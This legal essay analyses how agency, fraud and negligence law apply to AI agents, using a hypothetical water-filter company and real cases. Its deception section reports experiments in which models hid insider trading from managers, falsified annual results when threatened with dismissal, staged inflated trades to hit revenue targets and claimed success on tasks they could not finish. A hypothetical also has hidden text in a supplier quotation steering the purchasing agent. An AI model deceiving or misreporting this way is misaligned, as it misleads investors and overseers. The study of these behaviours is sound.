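The Restatement's test has five elements: the principal's assent, action on the principal's behalf, the principal's control, the agent's consent, and personhood on both sides. The full wording, which Kolt quotes, also calls agency a "fiduciary relationship", meaning the agent has to put the principal's interests first.

Joan Pell gave the principal's assent when she set up the agent. Because a human gave that assent, a court has no new reason to doubt it.

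The agent also appears to act on the company's behalf, since it orders in the company's name, spends the company's money and has no business of its own. The control requirement is met too. A principal must have the right to give instructions and end the arrangement but need not supervise every step, and Pell can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off at any time. The agent ignored her $20,000 limit, but human buyers who exceed their limits are still agents.

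The agent's consent is harder to establish. If Pell asks it to take over purchasing, it will say it would be happy to. The same answer from a human buyer would be good evidence of consent, because people turn down jobs they don't want and know that an employer can sue them for disloyalty. But developers train AI models to accept almost any lawful request, so the agent's answer is very weak evidence. The answer also has no legal effect, since software cannot owe the duties that consent would bring.

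The last element is personhood, which an AI agent cannot acquire through conduct, so one that behaved exactly like a good human buyer would still fall outside the definition. The 2006 Restatement already classed computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Its chief drafter, the law professor Deborah DeMott, takes the same position on AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a review of that article, quotes her description of an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". The AI agent is not the legal agent of either one. One reason is that legal agents are liable for losses they cause to their principals or to outsiders, so they need assets of their own.

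Some scholars want the law to treat software agents like human ones. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject this because AI agents are "fundamentally software", however human they seem. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority or going rogue, and look for ways to prevent those harms through software design.

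### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. Software may have no beliefs, but a court can ask instead what a sensible reader would have understood from Pell's instructions. By that test, the agent had no actual authority to spend $60,000, because the brief forbade it.

An agent's authority is harder to determine when its instructions are vague. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it should ask for permission and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists and lawyers both know this problem. A human buyer fills the gaps from a rough sense of what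 employers tolerate, but an AI agent may fill them differently.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see a principal's instructions to an agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Pell's March letter put the assistant in charge of "all orders", so the secret $20,000 limit does not protect the company.

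Suppose the agent agreed to pay $12 each for 5,000 housings that normally cost $8. The table shows how the result depends on what the supplier knew.

| What the supplier knew | Is Pell Water bound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the March letter said | Yes | The letter covered "all orders" and mentioned no limit |
| That the assistant was software | Yes | Pell had still chosen it to place the company's orders |
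| That orders above $20,000 needed Pell's approval | No | The supplier could not reasonably believe that the assistant had authority |
| The limit, and the assistant's assurance that Pell had lifted it | No | Agents cannot enlarge their authority by their own word |
| That hidden text in its own quotation had made the assistant accept the price | No | The supplier knew that Pell had not really agreed to the price |

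The bad price alone does not release the company, since buyers in a hurry often pay too much. If the agent had overpaid by half on an $18,000 order, Pell Water would be bound even to a supplier who knew about the limit. But if the price were $120 for an $8 housing, a reasonable supplier would suspect a malfunction and ask Pell before shipping. The law of mistake, tested in *Quoine v. B2C2*, might also help her.

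If the company is bound and Pell refuses the goods, the supplier can resell them. They would fetch $40,000 at the normal price, so Pell Water would owe the remaining $20,000 plus the costs of the resale. If the company is not bound but Pell learns the terms and sells the housings to her customers anyway, she ratifies the deal, which means she approves it after the fact, and the company owes the full $60,000.

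A human who claims to act for a company without any authority can be personally liable to a supplier who believed the claim. The supplier loses this remedy when software places the order. Suppose Pell had never written the letter and the agent had opened a new email account to order from a supplier who knew nothing about her. The supplier could have trouble proving apparent authority, and the agent would have no money of its own to pay a judgment.

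### Does the customer see an agent at all?

DeMott thinks apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" even though AI agents are not legal agents. The user of an AI agent has presented it to outsiders as something they can deal with, and the outsiders cannot tell whether it is following the user's instructions.

Mik objects that apparent authority requires the outsider to see two parties, a principal and somebody acting for the principal. A shopper who deals with a bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of the bot and the company as one party. The problem is worse when the software works in the background or when two AI agents deal with each other. Mik also suspects that the doctrine is redundant, because the user of a tool is already responsible for what it does.

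*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) fits Mik's account. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Moffatt applied after flying and did not receive the reduction.

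The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the website. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on) and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not need to rely on apparent authority, because it treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

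The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached an apparently opposite result. Sixth Tone reported that in June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence that it was wrong, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer proved false and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan of that amount.

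Liang lost. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the court's reasoning. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration of its own because Chinese law does not recognise it as a person. It also held that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and that the company had not used it to convey a decision to pay. Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise, the court added, because generated text is so unpredictable. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care and that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

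The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own services, so a passenger had every reason to think the answer was official. The Chinese company offered a general text generator with prominent warnings, and few users would think it had decided to insure every answer for 100,000 yuan. Both cases are best judged by what a reasonable person would have thought the company was committing to.

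The Chinese court's remark about unpredictable text could cause trouble if other courts applied it widely. An AI purchasing agent also generates its orders, so a supplier could never rely on those orders, and Pell could hold the company to its good deals while escaping the bad ones. The court limited its ruling to the circumstances of the case. A better rule would depend on whether the company had put the software in charge of making that kind of promise.

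DeMott's position also helps Pell. In the table, the supplier knew about the $20,000 limit, and the agent told the supplier that Pell had lifted it. If the agent is purely a tool, its emails are Pell's emails, and Pell has in effect announced the change herself. Agency law separates the principal's words from the agent's, so it limits the user's liability as well as creating it. A court that followed Mik could still reach the same result by finding that no reasonable supplier would rely on the software's assurance, but that argument is less certain to succeed.

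When both sides use AI agents, there may be no person who holds any belief at the time of the deal. A court could ask what a reasonable person at the supplier would have believed after reading the messages. This would preserve the rule's purpose, but the court would then be asking about an imaginary reader.

### Whose act is it?

In a different kind of dispute, everyone agrees that the software did something, and the court must decide which company or person acted through it. American courts have answered this question differently in two cases.

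Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through recruitment software that Workday sells to employers. He was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday under federal discrimination laws that cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed in 2024. She reasoned that if Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others, as alleged, employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. A company that sold employers a spreadsheet would not be their agent, even if they used it to filter out everyone over forty, because a spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished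 delegating the work to a person from delegating it to software.

The legal agent here is Workday, a company with assets, so the personhood requirement caused no difficulty. The judge also worried that, without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if a software company designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and hid this from employers. The judge dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His other federal claims concern the tools' effects and don't require proof of intent.

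The case against Workday has not yet gone to trial. In a later *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* order, in May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim. In early 2026 the judge held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported. On June 22, 2026, Workday lost most of another attempt to have claims dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The company calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

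Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company, depended on the federal hacking law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

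Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an injunction on March 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, users had let another company into their Facebook accounts, but their permission was not enough once Facebook had objected.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. It held that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the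 result but notes that it is narrow. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a user's permission is enough when a website objects, because the court decided only who had visited Amazon, not whether the visitor was allowed in. In a footnote, it left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented alongside McCarthy, points out that this could expose the users themselves to legal claims. Giving permission helps Perplexity under the hacking law, but it may break the shopper's contract with Amazon.

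Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry group supported Amazon in a brief, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and had left it unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied Amazon's request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

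The two cases involve different statutes, so they do not strictly conflict. Their facts can also reconcile them, because employers allegedly let Workday's tools make a decision, while the Comet user chose the task and the assistant carried it out. But that difference will shrink as people give shopping agents broader instructions. Someone who tells an assistant to buy whatever the household needs has delegated the choice of goods as fully as an employer who lets software reject applicants has delegated the choice of whom to reject. The Ninth Circuit's answer also depends on which computer contacts the website, so a developer that ran the same assistant in a browser on its own servers might lose.

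### What the agent knows

Under the Restatement, a principal is generally treated as knowing whatever an agent knows, or has reason to know, if it matters to the agent's duties. Otherwise a company could avoid inconvenient knowledge by leaving it with staff. The rule has exceptions, for example when the agent is secretly working against the principal.

Suppose the supplier had emailed Pell's AI agent to warn that one batch of housings cracks under high pressure, and the agent had filed the message without Pell ever seeing it. If a housing later burst in a customer's kitchen, the company could not sensibly claim it didn't know about the defect. A warning to a human buyer working for the company would have counted as notice to the company, and Pell had chosen to let software read its email.

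DeMott thinks this rule could "simplify litigation" over AI agents, whose inner workings outsiders cannot see, but warns that it might also treat users as knowing everything an agent could process or infer. Mik is more doubtful, because the rule was designed for knowledge in human brains, and what a model has learned is spread across billions of numerical weights and is hard to extract. A model may have been trained on an article about cracking plastics without connecting it to Pell's housings.

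Courts could treat the user as knowing what the agent received or looked up while doing the job. Emails, opened files and search results leave records that both sides can examine, and a human buyer would have known about them too. Knowledge from training should count only if the logs show that the agent used it. This would keep most of the rule's value without treating the owner of a small company as knowing everything in the agent's training data.

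### Loyalty and supervision

A human buyer who took a secret commission from the supplier would have to hand it over to Pell. An AI agent has no use for a commission, but its developer does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* observes that a developer can make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with it, through settings the user never sees. If Pell's developer did this, the disloyal party would be a company that may never have agreed to act for her. A court could use the reasoning in *Mobley* to treat a developer as an agent, but that reasoning comes from discrimination statutes, and a developer that only supplies access to a general model is closer to the spreadsheet seller.

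Desai and Riedl find that computer science's idea of an agent lacks duties of loyalty and conflict-of-interest rules. They want developers to include these in value alignment, the training that makes a model's behaviour fit human aims. This seems worthwhile, although a developer that profits from a hidden preference has little reason to train it away. A legal duty on the developer to disclose such arrangements would be easier to enforce.

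Principals also protect themselves by rewarding good work, checking on their agents and suing them when things go wrong. Kolt treats AI agents as a new case of this old problem and doubts that the usual solutions will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Pell's Friday summary would be reasonable supervision for an assistant who places two orders a week. An AI agent could place hundreds between summaries, and she cannot cut its pay or recover her losses from it.

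Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because software can prevent some acts that the law can only punish. Their main example is the API, the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. If Pell's bank accepted no payment request above $20,000 without her approval, the agent could not make a larger payment on its own, even if it tried. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

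They are probably right about payments. But Pell's agent caused the trouble by making a promise in an email, and the bank's limit would have blocked the payment without undoing the contract. The company would then owe $60,000 that its own software could not pay. To prevent the promise, the supplier's system would have to check the limit before accepting the order, as it would with an A-corp. A spending cap also cannot detect a bad bargain. Desai and Riedl imagine sales software that sells a product for half its value, and they mention a real entrepreneur whose AI tools quoted wrong prices. He honoured them and kept testing the software.

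The law of agency still works fairly well for outsiders. A supplier can rely on apparent authority, or on the simpler rule that treats messages sent by a company's tools as the company's own, without proving anything about the software's mind. But the rules that should protect Pell from her own agent fail, because they depend on a person who agreed to be loyal and can pay damages for breaking that agreement. She has to replace them with technical limits and a contract that makes the developer responsible, and a sole trader buying access to a large company's model will rarely be able to negotiate such a contract.

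## Fraud: who intended the deception?

Agency law can hold Pell Water to its AI agent's words regardless of what anybody intended, but in fraud the intention is part of the wrong. Suppose the email about the hospital contract also gave last year's sales as $900,000, a figure the investor had not requested. The accounts in the company's files show $600,000. Joan Pell knew nothing about the figure, or the rest of the email, until the investor had paid $100,000 for his shares.

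### What the investor must prove

His main federal claim would rest on Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 statute. He would have to prove the usual elements of fraud (a material falsehood, scienter, reliance and a resulting loss) and a connection to the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

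Pell Water counts as the maker of the statement because it had ultimate authority over what went out in its name. The other elements look provable too, so the claim depends on scienter.

A federal prosecutor would probably consider wire fraud. The crime requires a scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications such as email. The prosecutor must prove the intent beyond a reasonable doubt, but need not show that anyone believed the falsehood or lost money.

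*Hochfelder*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that mere carelessness is not enough for fraud, concerned auditors. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist. The auditors never discovered his rule that nobody else could open his mail. After his suicide in 1968, the customers sued the auditors for "inexcusable negligence" and expressly did not accuse them of fraud. The Court rejected their claim because the statute's words "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" describe deliberate wrongdoing. Pell's position resembles the auditors', since better supervision might have caught the falsehood, but the brokerage's president was lying and Pell Water may have no liar.

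A private plaintiff also needs good evidence early. Under a 1995 statute, the complaint must give particular facts that support a strong inference of scienter. The 2007 ruling in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* requires judges to compare that inference with innocent explanations. The same statute normally stops the plaintiff from demanding documents until the judge has decided whether the complaint meets this standard. Pell's investor would therefore have to argue about what she knew before he could see the agent's instructions and logs, which are the best evidence of it.

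### A company's state of mind

In the simplest case of corporate fraud, an employee lies on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, and the court treats the employee's intent as the company's. In securities fraud cases, some courts consider only the intent of those who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it. These people are often senior officers.

A federal appeals court held in 2009, in a case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Pooling what several employees knew, as in the Bank of New England case, therefore does not remove the need to find a guilty individual. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) rely on the Philip Morris ruling to argue that companies may escape criminal liability for what their AI agents do.

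Courts have come closest to doing without a named individual in an example Judge Richard Posner gave in 2008, when *Tellabs* returned to a lower court. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors would not have to identify the guilty official, because people who knew the truth would have had to approve such a dramatic announcement.

Posner's inference is a behavioural test, and AI agents weaken it. For a company to overstate its sales by half, someone used to have to write the figure, and usually someone else had to approve it, but Pell's agent sent the figure without anyone's approval.

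Agency law might still treat Pell Water as knowing its true sales, since its agent had access to the accounts. That would be enough to show that the company had notice of a fact, but not that it committed fraud, because an honest clerk who copied a number from the wrong column would leave the same correct accounts and the same false email.

### A program built to cancel

When people design software to deceive, courts can infer their intent from the design. Michael Coscia commissioned two programs to trade commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods at a set price on a later date. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud and of spoofing, the crime of placing an order with the intent to cancel it.

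In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) illustrates the method with a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at steadily falling prices. Other traders see what looks like a glut, the price drops, and the small order goes through. The trader cancels the large orders within milliseconds and then does the reverse to sell at a profit. Coscia's programs completed one cycle in copper in about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011 they placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

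Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were open. He also argued that nothing tangible separated him from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. The appeals court listed six pieces of evidence against him, four of which were trading statistics. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, for example, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.

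Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled a large order once a set time had passed (usually measured in milliseconds), somebody had filled part of it, or the small order had gone through. When asked why only the large orders had such rules, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The court upheld his conviction and three-year sentence.

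Suppose a firm gives a self-taught trading system profit as its only goal, and the system learns the same tactic. Its trading statistics could match Coscia's exactly. But there would be no programmer like Jeremiah Park to testify, and no cancellation rules written by a person. Investigators might still show that the large orders worked as decoys, but they could not infer from this that anyone at the firm wanted decoys.

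JD Supra's *First Ever Spoofing Conviction Upheld* notes that the ruling offers no guidance for cases without similar evidence of design. The US commodities regulator stated in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, so in such a case a prosecutor would need to show that somebody at the firm had noticed the pattern and kept the system running because of it.

### Criminal scienter without a criminal

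Peterson and Nolette, two lawyers who advise companies, worry that such cases will become common. In one of their hypotheticals, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to prepare its bills to the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins using inaccurate billing codes. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", but the staff were at most negligent. Constitutional due process generally prevents a court from imprisoning them for an act they did not direct, join or know about.

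In *Blame It on the Bot*, Robbins and Pietragallo (2025) warn of an opposite danger they call "intent laundering". They compare two health systems whose software inflates bills. One trained its software on the cases that had brought in the most money, and every design choice pushed it towards higher bills. The other trained its software only on good medical practice, and the software found the profitable combinations of diagnoses by itself. The bills look the same from outside, and neither program contains a line of code that commits fraud.

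They suggest looking for evidence of human choices around the software. Investigators could search for emails about "optimizing" it for revenue, the reasons for choosing the training data, and safeguards that managers rejected. They could also feed the software invented patients and see which details change its recommendations. This should catch the first health system. The second would avoid a criminal conviction, which seems right if its staff really had no idea, though the government should still get its money back.

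The developer is harder to convict, because the crime of helping someone else commit a crime generally requires wanting it to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts the prosecutions of the advertising website Backpage and the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on how to reword them, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms it offered everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, while one that markets an agent for getting reluctant investors to pay, and tunes it on whatever made them pay, is closer to Backpage.

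Peterson and Nolette expect jurors' understanding of "knowingly" to change as people get used to AI agents. That would be a poor way to close the gap, since defendants would learn the new meaning only at trial. Peterson and Nolette also suggest that legislatures reduce the required state of mind for some crimes to gross negligence or ordinary negligence, or drop the requirement altogether. US food and drug law already lets courts convict responsible executives of misdemeanours without proof of intent. Extending that rule to felonies with sentences of up to ten years would face the due process objection that Peterson and Nolette raise.

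### Deception nobody asked for

In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm that was under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and hid the reason in its report to a fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the experiment supplied the role and the goal, so the result doesn't show that an intent to deceive originated in the model. The objection is fair, but it would not necessarily help a defendant, because if the prompt explains the deception, a court has reason to look at whoever wrote the prompt.

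*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario on seven openly available models. The instructions ranged from "ethical" to "ruthless" and the pressure from weak to a threat to the firm's survival, with 100 trials of each combination. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three agents in 68.2%. In 31.0% of all single-agent runs and 62.2% of all team runs, the system also hid the tip in its report and kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. These averages include prompts that put profit above everything, and the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

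*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to Pell's case. The researchers gave an AI agent a company's financial files for five years and had it report each year's result to the board. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. In the prompt, they warned the agent that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and indicated that its work might not be fully monitored. They tested four models from 2025, five times each. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate. The agents reported false profits in 7 of 20 runs for the first loss-making year, 10 of 20 for the second and 14 of 20 for the third. They often overwrote the original data as well.

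Newer models have produced misleading accounts in less obvious ways. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), AI agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade. In the main runs the agents only had to maximise their income, and the researchers saw no misconduct. They then gave two competing coffee roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, and added in the prompt, "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision."

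OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could record $30,000 of revenue. When a second copy of the model ran the other firm, the two made such a trade in all three runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents deceived nobody in the simulation, since they proposed the swaps openly and the rules allowed them. But a real company that reported such sales to investors could be sued for fraud, and its managers could truthfully deny having ordered them.

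Agents sometimes make false reports without being pressured. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple tasks that they could not complete, such as reading a missing file. The agents frequently made up the result and reported success. Pell's agent might likewise have invented its sales figure because it failed to open the accounts.

### What a false statement now proves

None of this settles whether a particular falsehood came from the software or from a manager. Knowing which model was used can help, as data from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) suggest. The researchers tested 18 models in simulated customer service. Before each conversation, they asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and they counted only cases where it answered correctly, so a false denial could not be simple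 ignorance. The models made false claims in about a quarter of cases when they had a business incentive but no instruction to lie, and in about 69% when they were instructed to lie.

The averages hide large differences. The table shows three of the models, with the rates averaged over more and less trusting customers. The last column gives the evidence ratio, which here is how many times as often the false claim appears when somebody has ordered it as when nobody has.

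| Model | False claims when told to lie | False claims with only an incentive | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 1.6% | about 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 12.5% | about 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% | about 1.6 |

A false claim is fairly strong evidence that somebody asked for it if it came from Claude Sonnet 5, but hardly any evidence if it came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No court should use these numbers directly, because they come from customer service rather than investor emails and the 1.6% is based on only a handful of cases. But an expert could run the same comparison with the defendant's own model and prompts.

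Such evidence can help either side. If a model often makes false statements without being told to, the innocent explanation that *Tellabs* requires a judge to consider becomes more convincing. But a company that knew its model behaved this way and still let it write to investors looks reckless.

### Recklessness, wilful blindness and carrying on

Courts that accept recklessness under Rule 10b-5 usually require an extreme departure from ordinary care, and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant knew about or that was too obvious to miss.

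A manager may know that an agent sometimes gets things wrong but have no reason to doubt a particular email. If each email has a 1% chance of containing a serious falsehood, the chance that at least one of 200 emails to investors contains one is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). A court that looks only at the email in question may find no recklessness, because that email was 99% likely to be fine. It would be more sensible to judge the decision to send 200 unchecked emails, because that is the decision the manager made.

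Criminal cases about other dangers suggest that specific warnings matter most. According to Just Security, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. In Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian and charged the distracted backup driver instead. Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour in California, had seen or heard about some 30 earlier incidents, and the state's highest court held that the killing could be murder if she had consciously endangered life.

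Wilful blindness counts as knowledge only if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Robbins and Pietragallo think prosecutors could use the doctrine against a health system that installs an AI tool, sees its government revenue triple and never investigates why. Merely failing to ask might not count as a deliberate step, but cancelling an audit would.

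Liability can also begin later. Robbins and Pietragallo describe a laboratory that gives doctors a free AI tool and pays them for data to train it. At first the tool has no bias. After a year, doctors who use it are sending the laboratory 80% of their tests, and after 18 months both sides know about the pattern and carry on. Each payment after that could be a new offence. This is often the most promising route for a prosecutor, because the case depends on what people did once they knew rather than on what they expected from the software.

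### Laws that ask for less

Some statutes avoid much of the problem. The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money, requires no intent to defraud and counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Peterson and Nolette note that some civil statutes also double or triple the damages, which may deter companies well enough without a criminal case. The Act would apply to their hypothetical hospital if its managers had ignored obvious signs, but Pell's investor cannot use it.

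The SEC can bring a case more easily than a private investor can. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 but not under two parts of an older statute, one of which covers obtaining money through untrue statements in the sale of securities. Most courts do not let private investors sue under those two parts, and the SEC might not pursue a $100,000 sale by a one-person company.

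State law is more useful to the investor. Most states let a buyer of securities recover the price from a seller who made a material misstatement, unless the seller proves that it did not know the statement was false and could not have found out with reasonable care. Pell Water would struggle to prove that, because the true figure was in its own files. Ordinary contract law also usually lets a buyer undo a purchase induced by a material misstatement, even if the seller made the misstatement innocently.

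### Deciding Pell Water's case

The result for fraud depends on what Joan Pell knew and when. The table assumes that the investor can prove everything else.

| What Pell knew | His Rule 10b-5 claim | Wire fraud charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she had seen no warning signs | Probably fails, because she was careless at most | No basis |
| The agent had twice sent inflated figures to other investors, and she left it running | Probably succeeds on recklessness | Difficult, because leaving it on may not prove an intent to defraud |
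| A friend warned her about inflated figures, and she had the agent drop investor emails from its Friday summary | Succeeds, because wilful blindness counts as knowledge | Realistic |
| She read the email before he paid and kept quiet | Succeeds | Strong |
| She learned the truth after he paid, then gave the same figure to a second investor | Fails for him, succeeds for the second investor | Strong for the second sale |

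On the facts given, the top row applies. Telling an agent to keep investors "informed and confident" is unwise, but keeping them informed at least means telling them the truth. The claim would be stronger if she had left the method up to the agent and threatened to replace it unless it raised $100,000 by June, since the experiments show that such prompts can lead to deception. A sole trader might honestly say she had never heard of those experiments, but a bank with a department for testing AI models could not.

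The investor should still get his $100,000 back from Pell Water under state law. If the company has already spent the money, he could try to recover it from Pell personally, because many state securities laws also make the people who control a seller liable. To avoid liability, she would have to prove that she did not know about the false figure and could not have discovered it with reasonable care, and her main evidence would be a one-page summary she read on Fridays.

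## Negligence: whom to compare an AI system with

The parents of the sick baby have an easier task than Pell Water's investor, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on what Joan Pell knew or meant. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of injury. But the reasonable person is an imaginary human being, whereas the bad advice about the water filter came from software.

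### The haystack and the barge

The classic authority for the external standard Holmes described is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Rane's *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts that Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land and that his neighbour repeatedly warned him it might catch fire. Menlove said he would chance it. He then built a chimney inside the stack, and the stack later caught fire and burned down his neighbour's property. Menlove argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have seen the danger. The court held him to the care of a man of ordinary prudence, because a standard based on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

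The reasonable person differs from the average person. In Rane's example, the average driver may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable driver would not. The difference matters for AI because most statistics about human performance describe averages.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the loss (L):

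B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 2% chance of breaking loose and doing $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2,000, so the owner should pay $500 for an attendant who would prevent it, but need not pay $3,000. If the attendant would prevent only half of such accidents, he is worth $1,000. Adjusting for effectiveness in this way is important when the precaution is a person watching a machine.

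### The user's care and the system's conduct

When a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can make two separate claims against the employer. The first is that the employer was careless in hiring, training or supervising the driver. The second is that the driver was careless, in which case the employer has to pay even if it did everything right.

Accidents involving AI raise the same two issues. A court can use the ordinary reasonable person to decide whether somebody took enough care in choosing, testing and supervising an AI system. How to judge the system's own conduct is much less clear, because nobody has settled what to compare it with. Scholars were slow to take up either issue. Selbst (2020) observed in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that work on AI and tort law had mostly set negligence aside.

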